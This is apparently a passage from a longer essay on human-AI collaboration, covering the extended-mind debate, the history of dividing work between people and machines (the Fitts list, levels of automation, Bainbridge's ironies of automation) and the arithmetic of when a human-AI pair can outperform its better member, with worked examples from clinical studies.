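Gregory Bateson, an English anthropologist who had taken up cybernetics, thought that the boundary of a mind depends on what we want to explain. *Form, Substance, and Difference* (Bateson, 1970) describes a man felling a tree with an axe. The shape of the cut affects what the man sees, which affects his nerves and muscles, which move the axe, which changes the cut. To explain any stroke, we have to follow the whole circuit. Bateson called such a circuit the simplest unit of mind.

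Gregory Bateson imagined a blind man tapping along with a stick, and asked whether the man's mind ends at his skin, at the handle or at the tip. He called these nonsense questions. He thought the system's boundary should be drawn so that it doesn't cut any pathway of information needed for the explanation. An explanation of how the man walks has to include the man, the stick and the street, but the stick can be left out when explaining how he eats lunch.

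This rule works well for the prostate study. We have to include the AI to explain a verdict that a doctor gave after seeing its marks, but not to explain the same doctor's unaided verdict. But this half-coupled pair did not form a circuit, so it fails Bateson's stricter test.

Bateson's broad idea of mind has consequences that are hard to accept. He treated "mind" as another word for a cybernetic system, which would make a steam engine and its governor a very simple mind. He also found mind in whole ecosystems and compared the largest mind to God. He admitted that when he cut down a tree, he still thought "Gregory Bateson" was doing it. Jonathan Tudge (2018) raised a more practical difficulty in the mailing-list thread *Bateson on thinking relatively*. Everything in the circuit matters, but explaining how it runs doesn't help someone who wants to cut trees better decide which part to change.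 That person can buy a sharper axe, but would not know how to work on their central nervous system.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a narrower claim in *The extended mind* (1998). They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their imagination, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. If the implant's work would count as thinking, they saw no reason to exclude the computer's, since the only difference is location.

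This reasoning is known as the *parity principle*. When part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends the principle from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

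They gave four conditions that make Otto's case so clear:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about their last condition, that the person must have consciously accepted the information at some point, because people may acquire beliefs without doing so. They also thought that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. On that view, stealing Otto's notebook would be more like injuring him than like stealing his umbrella.

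### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa put their objection as a joke. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and have Clark answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They object that Clark looks only at how an object interacts with a thinker and ignores what happens inside the object. Clark (2006) discusses the mistake under their name for it, the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a thinking process merely because it is connected to one.

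A defender can reply that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Engelbart's descent through the computer shows why we shouldn't expect to find thinking inside a component. This answers the joke but doesn't explain why the neuron belongs to the thinking system and the desk doesn't. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that removing the outside part lowers a person's competence, as removing part of the brain would. But cutting the power to the screen also ruins a Tetris player's performance, and nobody thinks the power station is part of the player's mind.

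Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher think that Clark and Chalmers's main argument doesn't commit the fallacy, but that the accusation raises the important question of when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. In *Cognitive Spread*, they answer that the system must deal in meanings and, as a whole, take responsibility for doing so. This test is demanding because, although a doctor can withdraw a verdict and explain what went wrong, it isn't clear what it would mean for the doctor and the AI to do this together. Responsibility in their sense also isn't the same as legal liability. And if we have to know who takes responsibility for a judgment before we can draw the boundary of the mind, we can't use that boundary to find out who is responsible.

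*Embedded cognition*, a more modest theory, accounts for the same cases by holding that thinking relies heavily on its surroundings without including them. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, supporters of the extended mind count some of those surroundings as literal parts of the mind. Adams and Aizawa take the more modest view, holding that when people use pencils, computers or telescopes, thinking processes in the head interact with processes outside it that aren't thinking. Their claim is about how people currently use tools, so it leaves open whether a mind could ever extend beyond the head.

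Taking tools away can't decide between these theories, because both predict that Otto won't find the museum without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers appealed to simplicity instead. We could say that Otto believed the address was in his notebook and then read it, but they thought this explanation added a pointless step. For many purposes it does, but someone who wants to know how Otto might go wrong needs that step, because people can lose or alter a notebook in ways that they can't lose or alter a memory.

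A critic who is sure that looking something up isn't remembering could also use the parity principle to conclude that a notebook-like device inside the skull wouldn't be memory. Settling the disagreement requires an independent account of what makes a process thinking. One proposal is that brain states have meaning of their own, while marks on paper get theirs from people. But someone who pictures a Venn diagram is surely thinking, even though the circles get their meaning only from convention.

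The four conditions are the best reply to the remaining worry that, if notebooks count, libraries and the whole Internet might too. A boundary that wide would explain nothing. The conditions exclude a guidebook that someone consults once, and Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of them for most people. They allowed that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite dishes might store some of the customer's beliefs. They also accepted that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, but a blurred boundary can still be useful if the central cases are clear.

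Clark later added another limit, that the biological organism remains the core and most active part of the system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this by describing systems with a machine at the centre and people as its extensions. This is close to Licklider's "humanly extended machine", and it reverses the usual question of whether a machine can be part of a person's extended system. A radiologist who only confirms what an AI has flagged might be part of the machine's extended system.

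### Whether generative AI meets the conditions

Generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, fits the parity principle awkwardly because few people could do in their heads what a chatbot does. *From computers to cultivation* describes another version of the extended-mind idea, in which outside resources can supplement the brain's work without duplicating it, as pencil and paper do in long multiplication. Generative AI fits that version more easily, but so do most tools, which makes the four conditions a better test.

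| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without it | Yes | For some users |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually |
| The person accepts it automatically | Yes | For users who don't check |
| The person accepted it earlier | Yes | Not if the text is new |

A chatbot's newly generated answer clearly fails the last condition. Otto's notebook contains what he decided to write down, but a chatbot can produce a claim its user has never considered. If the user already believed the claim before asking, the belief was not in the chatbot.

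A different problem is that the condition of automatic acceptance favors careless users. By this standard, a person who believes whatever appears on the screen has a better claim to an extended mind than a person who checks every answer. Yet accepting a machine's output without checking is also how automation bias causes harm.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a store of text can extend a language model, rather than its user, in the way that the notebook extends Otto. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions in the manner of Clark. When someone asks a question, an app searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and passes them to GPT-3.5, which writes the answer. Without the passages or an instruction to impersonate Clark, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With the passages,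 it identified the man with the notebook.

They found two reasons for doubt. The model had evidently learned some of Clark's philosophy in training, since it could identify Otto without the passages when told to impersonate Clark. They decided this didn't matter much, because people who can multiply in their heads still use paper. The more serious difficulty is that Otto opens his own notebook, while a separate app fetched the passages for the model. They concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they noted that this was the lead author's view and that they did not all give the point the same weight. The second objection does not apply to newer models that can start their own searches.

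By the same test, the doctors in the prostate study resemble Digital Andy more than Otto, because they didn't ask for the AI's marks. Someone who decides to ask a chatbot a question is closer to Otto.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work that is partly the person's and partly the AI's, placing it between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and extended cognition. The term fits a writer who accepts a suggested sentence they would never have written but recognize as what they wanted. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further criterion for extended cognition. Otto can correct his notebook himself, but the user of a commercial chatbot depends on a company that can change or withdraw the model.

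Education researchers have taken up the same ideas. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity. A tool could therefore extend what a student can do today while leaving the student to practise less. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws on *distributed cognition*, a tradition that Edwin Hutchins's study of airline cockpits helped to establish. Researchers in this tradition examine how people, tools and practices share a task, so they don't have to decide whose mind the AI belongs to. This seems the better starting point for most questions about human–machine work, because the AI can contribute a great deal without being counted as part of a person.

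### What a boundary leaves open

Conceptual argument can rule out bad reasons for drawing a boundary around a thinking system. Neither being outside the skin nor being connected to a thinker is enough to settle whether something is part of the system. Argument can also help us choose a boundary that suits our purpose. A hospital that wants to explain its error rate should treat the doctor and the software as one system, but an examiner deciding whether a doctor can work without the software should treat them separately.

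We can't use these arguments to determine how well a given pair performs, since the doctors' scores are the same whether we call the AI a tool, a partner or part of the doctor's mind. Tong argues that lasting gains come when AI becomes an internal component of a person's thinking, and that this resolves the puzzle of teams that do worse than the AI alone. This is a prediction about performance, so testing it requires an experiment that compares such people with the AI alone and with other users. Engelbart (1963) was more cautious, calling his own framework tentative in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*. He wrote that no existing theory was adequate by itself for evaluating a whole system, so improving a system would take experiments.

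Clark and Chalmers's paper illustrates the gap with Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto except that some time ago he wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street. He relies on his notebook as constantly as Otto does and trusts it as much, so it has the same claim to be part of his mind, even though he ends up on the wrong street when he follows it.

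## How engineers divided work between people and machines

Someone who designs a control room has to decide which tasks to give the operator and which to give the machine. Engineers and psychologists have been writing rules for this since the early 1950s, and the phrase "human in the loop" took on its present meaning during that time. In the older sense, which comes from control engineering, the loop is a feedback circuit and the person is one of its working parts. For example, a pilot sees on an instrument that the aircraft is tilting, moves the stick, and watches the error shrink. Ephrath and Young still used the phrase this way in 1981, when they contrasted "man-in-the-loop" detection of aircraft faults, by someone who is flying, with detection by someone who only monitors. A doctor who signs a report written by software is barely in the loop in this sense.

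### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and nine co-authors described four possible systems: one that was fully automatic, one that was automatic but monitored by people, one that was mostly automatic but left certain critical functions to people, and one that people ran with better computers and displays. To help choose among them, the group compared what people and the machines of the day did well.

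| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
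| Judgement | |

Measurements supported some of these entries. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night, but disoriented pilots who suddenly saw their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft. Each entry is a testable claim about the machines of its time, and Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what later machines might do. Several entries are no longer true. Machine learning derives general rules from examples, and the AI in the prostate study recognised cancer better than the doctors did.

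Many engineers took a simple rule from the list: give each function to whichever party does it better. If hᵢ is how well the person performs function i and mᵢ is how well the machine does, the person gets the function when hᵢ > mᵢ. This is good design advice only if hᵢ stays the same however the other functions are divided.

Fitts's group wrote that people make poor monitors because they get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, which is the reverse of most human oversight of AI today. For example, equipment could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

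In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. He accepted the facts in the list, but argued that an engineer can make the comparison only by describing both in a machine's terms, such as speed and accuracy. Once a task is described that way, he reasoned, someone can build a machine to do it, so the comparison always ends with a machine replacing the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse.

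By 1962 Fitts himself regretted the list, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading". But Jordan's argument doesn't rule out all comparison. The list included judgement even though nobody in 1951 could describe it in a machine's terms, and we need to know where people and machines are each weak to tell whether they complement each other. Comparing them doesn't show how they will perform together, though. Nobody could have predicted from the separate scores of the prostate doctors and the AI that the pair would score between them.

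In the late 1990s, the list was still the most common method practitioners used to allocate functions. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) judged that engineers had made little progress on the problem in more than 60 years.

### Levels of automation

The Fitts rule assigns each function entirely to a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed a way to divide a function between the two, because they were writing about underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people steer from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do such work alone, but a computer could take over part of it. Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels, shown here in the slightly revised form that later became standard. The right-hand column adds today's labels.

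| Level | What the computer does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | On the loop, if the action can be stopped or undone |
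| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | On the loop in name |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects the event for reporting | On the loop in name |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | Out of the loop |

If the operator isn't paying attention, the machine doesn't act at level 5, but it goes ahead at level 6.

The scale also shows that an approver may contribute little selection. A yes-or-no decision supplies at most one bit, and if the person approves 99 of every 100 recommendations, the average falls to about 0.08 bits per decision. That small amount may still be valuable, since the rejected recommendation might have wrecked the vehicle.

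Sheridan called directing a machine in this way *supervisory control*. The supervisor plans the work, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses faults, intervenes if necessary and learns from the results. A single number can't describe all of that, and in 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

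In a car's collision-warning system, for example, radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software divides this by the closing speed to find the time left before a crash. Acquiring and analysing information are therefore almost fully automatic. A buzzer then prompts the driver to brake, which puts deciding at about level 4. Acting stays at level 1 because only the driver can press the pedal. Automatic emergency braking uses the same measurements but raises both deciding and acting to about level 7.

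Suppose the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second and the buzzer sounds when it is 50 metres away. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking and hits the lorry at about 9 metres a second. If the system brakes at once, the car stops with 25 metres to spare. The system's analysis is equally good in both cases, but the driver can't act on it soon enough to avoid the crash.

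Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each function mainly by four effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. They called this an objective basis for deciding what to automate, but the scheme is a classification, so any objectivity has to come from measuring those effects.

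Researchers had suggested that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved, making them more aware of what was going on and better able to cope when they had to step back in. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that tested this idea by varying the level of automation in a simulated control task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partly automated and fully automated versions of a combat pilot's task. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Tracking error was highest under manual control, but participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

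*Task partitioning effects* uses this result to argue, on performance grounds, for leaving weapon release to the pilot. The result is good evidence that partial automation keeps people more alert, but it doesn't show how often an alert pilot would stop a wrongful attack. Much of the case for keeping people in control of weapons is also about responsibility, which response times can't settle.

Levels of automation don't identify who is responsible for the outcome either. David Kaber of North Carolina State University includes this among the criticisms of levels in a paper summarised in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. A person at level 5 makes the final decision, but whether that person deserves the blame for a bad recommendation depends on much else, including whether they had any way to check it.

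Another objection to a single scale is that it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work Tong reviews, replaces it with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and recommends designs that are high on both. A digital camera, for example, focuses and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer controls the picture by choosing the subject and the moment. The advice is sensible, but the camera and the photographer control different functions, so the four-function scheme could describe the camera just as well. The example doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared. When a person and a machine give conflicting commands to the same function, such as the brakes, one still has to override the other.

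### Why the leftover tasks are the hard ones

The Fitts rule assumes that automating one function won't affect how well a person performs the others. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why it does. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, and her central argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate.
2. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which are mostly to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
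3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People acquire and keep these mainly by controlling the process.
5. Automation stops them from controlling it.

The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with little practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring the process may control it like a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

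Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that someone hasn't thought about since passing the exam. Even an expert needs time to work out what the plant is doing, and operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone responding to an alarm can't. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation of operators wouldn't have.

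In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator can't recalculate its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and human judgement is a doubtful standard for approving decisions it wasn't good enough to make. A doctor has the same difficulty when checking an AI that reads scans better than they do.

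Bainbridge's argument about operators is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that automation makes a plant more dangerous. Suppose a manual plant has ten emergencies a year and its practised operators mishandle 5% of them, causing one accident every two years. If automation cuts the emergencies to one a year and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 30%, there will be about one accident every three years. The plant is safer even though its operators are six times as likely to mishandle an emergency. Whether automation makes a real plant safer depends on how quickly skills fade and how often operators have to take over. Bainbridge's short paper brought together other people's findings and measured neither.

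She recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down cheaply and safely. For systems that can't, such as an aircraft in flight, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

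### The pair as the unit of design

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods went further by treating the person and the machine as one *joint cognitive system* rather than as separate things to be fitted together. They asked how well the whole system stays in control of its task. This resembles Bateson's rule of following the entire circuit, but their reason is practical, since some failures are not in the person or the machine alone.

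Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tank has a slowly growing leak, a controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little wider every hour. An operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level drops quickly. The controller worked as designed and the operator read the gauge correctly, but the combined system failed to detect the leak. Showing the operator the valve's position would have revealed it hours earlier.

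Dekker and Woods (2002) concluded that engineers should stop asking who does what and instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together." They argued that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills, whereas lists of relative strengths are based on the idea that it substitutes one worker for another.

Their claim about substitution can be tested by automating one task and seeing whether people get better or worse at another. Studying the person and machine together is a choice of method, and it is justified if it uncovers failures, like the leaking tank, that inspecting each part separately would miss.

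Designers still have to answer the old question. They must decide, for example, whether an aircraft's flaps will move automatically, and advice to make people and machines get along doesn't help them choose. Parasuraman and his colleagues had also accepted that automation changes what people do, and meant their scheme to account for those changes. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can foresee the changes well enough to divide the work in advance. The leaking tank suggests that they often can't, which is a good reason to treat any division as provisional until people have used the system, including when it fails.

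### Teammates and tools

Research on human–machine teaming examines what people and machines need to work together. In 2004 Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues argued that team members must be able to predict one another's actions, redirect one another as conditions change, and maintain enough shared knowledge to coordinate, and that machines generally did these things badly.

Older studies that Bainbridge reviewed show what can go wrong. In one, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, Chu and Rouse had the computer take over decisions when tasks began to queue up. But H. W. Sinaiko had observed operators leaving the computer to make assignments when they had little to do and overriding it when they were busy. A computer designed to take over when operators are busy will conflict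 with operators who take back control at those times.

Machines can also direct people. Tong describes *active learning*, in which a program selects the examples it rates most ambiguous for a person to label. He also reports decades of research linking the performance of human teams to how much their members share an understanding of the task, the equipment, each other's abilities and who does what. He expects people to develop the same understanding with machines that explain themselves. Evidence from human teams only weakly supports this prediction, because a machine's explanation may not reflect how it reached a decision, as a colleague's usually does. The prediction also implies that an update that makes a machine more accurate overall could make the pair perform worse, if the new version errs on cases where its user has learned to trust it.

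Shneiderman objects to calling software a "teammate". A teammate shares goals and can be held to a promise, and he fears that the word leads designers to imitate human companions and obscures who is responsible. He prefers to speak of "supertools" and remotely operated devices, which keep a person in charge.

Defenders of the word "teaming" can reply that it describes a coordination problem and doesn't credit the machine with feelings or rights. Unlike a hammer, some software can start tasks, change its plan and finish while its user is in a meeting. Such software has to report what it did and accept new instructions, and research on teams is a natural place to look for ways to arrange that.

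Both sides want machines that people can predict and redirect, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. Shneiderman is right that a machine can meet both requirements without being a colleague, so designers don't need the word. Researchers could test his worry about responsibility by giving people identical software, calling it a colleague for some and a tool for others, and comparing how much each group relies on it and whom they blame. In the experiments mentioned earlier, observers held the human member of a human–AI team more responsible for a failure, which suggests that a machine partner doesn't always reduce the blame placed on people.

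### When the user sets the level

Fitts, Sheridan and most of their successors wrote for designers who would decide how to divide the work and build that division into the system. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that someone using a language model makes that decision again with each request. The same model can correct a person's essay or write a whole essay from a title. A level of automation therefore describes a single request, and readers often can't tell the level from the finished text alone.

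One proposal is to mark the text as the model writes it. The model first classifies the request as assistive (editing existing writing) or creative (writing something new). Each role has its own randomly chosen half of the model's vocabulary, and the software makes words from the chosen role's half slightly more likely. A checker later counts the words from each half. In a passage of 200 words or word fragments, about 100 would come from a given half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 would be strong evidence that the model had that role.

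The researchers tested the method on film reviews, news articles, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts, and found that it could distinguish the two roles while preserving the quality of the writing. They used only two models, both tiny by current standards. The method works only if the company running the model cooperates. It also records what the user asked for, which is a poor measure of what the user contributed. Someone who spends a week on a detailed outline and then asks the model to write the essay could get the same mark as someone who typed only a title.

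## When a pair can be more accurate than its better member

Engineers who divide work between a person and a machine usually hope the pair will do better than either would alone. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer, we can use simple arithmetic to work out when this can happen.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases. The person gets 80 right and the machine gets 90 right. Their errors are independent, so the machine is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong.

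| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and because the question is yes-or-no, one of them must be right in each. If the pair always follows the machine, it scores 90. If it flips a coin on each disagreement, it gets 13 of the 26 right on average and scores 85. If it always picks the right answer in those cases, it scores 98, missing only the two cases that both got wrong.

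Now suppose that the person is also wrong in all ten cases that the machine gets wrong. Both are right in 80 cases, only the machine is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. No way of choosing between their answers can then score more than 90. Their separate scores are still 80 and 90, so we can't tell from those scores alone whether synergy is possible.

In general,

pair's score = machine's score + machine errors corrected − right machine answers spoiled

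The pair therefore beats the machine only if the person corrects more of the machine's errors than they spoil of its right answers. This is hard when the machine is the better of the two. With independent errors, the person has 8 chances to correct the machine and 18 chances to spoil a right answer. Someone who overrules the machine in half of the 8 and a quarter of the 18 corrects 4 errors and spoils 4.5 right answers, so the pair scores 89.5, slightly worse than the machine alone. That person was twice as likely to overrule the machine when it was wrong as when it was right, but they would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely for the pair to beat the machine.

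Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses the 98 instead of the 90 as the benchmark for a pair. A rule that picks one of the two answers can at best match this benchmark. When the answer is a number, a pair can sometimes beat it by producing a new answer. If the person suggests a dose of 10, the machine suggests 20 and the right dose is 16, their average of 15 is closer than either suggestion.

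Averaging doesn't help in the same way with probabilities on a yes-or-no question. If the person says 60%, the machine says 80% and the truth is yes, every figure in between is worse than 80%. To beat the machine, the pair needs a figure higher than both. Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely and that each party reaches 80% from separate evidence. Each then has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or about 94%.

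Ferrario suggests that the stricter benchmark may suit high-stakes work. It is a useful upper limit but a harsh test, because a pair that scored 97 would fail it even though the pair made only 3 errors and the machine alone made 10.

### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions into eight *reliance patterns* by whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were each right (1) or wrong (0).

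| Pattern | Person first | Machine | Final | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared error stood |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person dropped a shared error |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted good advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person accepted bad advice |
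| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejected bad advice |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The person dropped a shared right answer |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | A shared right answer stood |

*Human correction* means that when the final answer follows the person against the machine, the person is right more often than not, so 101 is more common than 010. *Algorithmic correction* is the equivalent for the machine, so 011 is more common than 100. If the pair always keeps an answer that both parties gave, it has synergy exactly when both kinds of correction hold. If the machine is also more accurate than the person, human correction alone is necessary and sufficient for synergy.

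People do sometimes drop shared answers. Allowing for that, the pair beats the machine exactly when

Pr(101) + Pr(001) > Pr(110) + Pr(010)

and it beats the person exactly when

Pr(011) + Pr(001) > Pr(110) + Pr(100)

The pair has synergy when both inequalities hold. These conditions require only that the question have a yes-or-no answer that someone can later verify, and that researchers have recorded all three answers. The errors don't have to be independent, because the inequalities just tally the recorded answers. They show exactly where a pair gains and loses accuracy but, like the definition of synergy, they apply only to past cases.

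Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven clinical studies in which doctors answered, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The two right-hand columns count the times a doctor kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Doctor alone | AI alone | Pair | Kept a right answer (101) | Kept a wrong answer (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
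| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The pair was more accurate than its better member in the last three studies, where the AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

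The pattern is real, but their counts don't support that explanation. In the four failures, doctors who were right at first kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. In the colorectal study, which had synergy, they did so only 64% of the time. The doctors in the four failures mostly went wrong by rejecting good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 16% to 41% of cases, compared with 77% in the colorectal study.

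A strong machine can produce the trap even if nobody becomes less vigilant. Someone who keeps their own answer in a fixed share of all disagreements will satisfy human correction only if they are more accurate than the machine, because otherwise they are the one who is wrong in most disagreements. Campagner and colleagues recommend making people work harder before they accept an AI's answer, but in these four studies, helping doctors recognise good advice would probably have been more effective.

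The X-ray study shows why the general inequalities are needed. Doctors abandoned a right answer they shared with the AI 16 times and a shared wrong answer 10 times, a net loss of 6 correct judgments. They also rejected bad advice more often than good, which gained them 36 correct judgments over the AI, so the pair finished 30 ahead. This is the largest gain of the seven, but it comes from only 288 judgments. That total is puzzling because the paper describes seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would give 84 judgments if each orthopaedist read each image once.

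Besides the AI's lead, the studies differed in the AI itself, which was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. In all seven, participants made their final decision after a second look at the case, which might have improved some answers even without advice.

### Mixing answers with fixed weights

A doctor who sees an AI's answer may move only part of the way towards it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies when this kind of mixing can produce synergy. It divides cases into types and assumes that the pair's error on each type depends only on the person's and the machine's errors and lies between them. In the paper's example, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5, and half the records are of each type. The figures are average errors, measured in grades.

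| | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Weight on doctor | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| All records | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The pair beats the machine because the doctor has less influence on the records that doctors grade badly. If the doctor's weight were the same on both types of record, the pair's error would be a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50, which can't be less than 0.50. A fixed weight therefore never gives synergy in this model. Synergy is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

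Synergy is possible even when both parties find the same cases harder. In another example, the doctor's error is 1.48 on the first type of case and 0.02 on the second, while the machine's is 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first type, but the machine is more accurate on that type and the doctor on the second, and the same weights again reduce the pair's error to 0.45.

Donahue and colleagues also found that, in their model, a pair with synergy always does worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. The pair could improve on the person for every type only if the machine were also better for every type, and then synergy would be impossible. In the table, the error on type 2 records rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If those records mostly came from one group of patients, that group would be worse off with the AI even though the average had improved.

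All this depends on the assumption that the pair's error lies between the errors of its two members. That assumption fails in the dose example, where the suggestions of 10 and 20 were wrong by 6 and 4 but their average was wrong by only 1. The result about fixed weights applies, for example, to someone who consults the machine on a random half of cases, but not to someone who averages numerical estimates whose errors can cancel.

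### Why confidence is not enough

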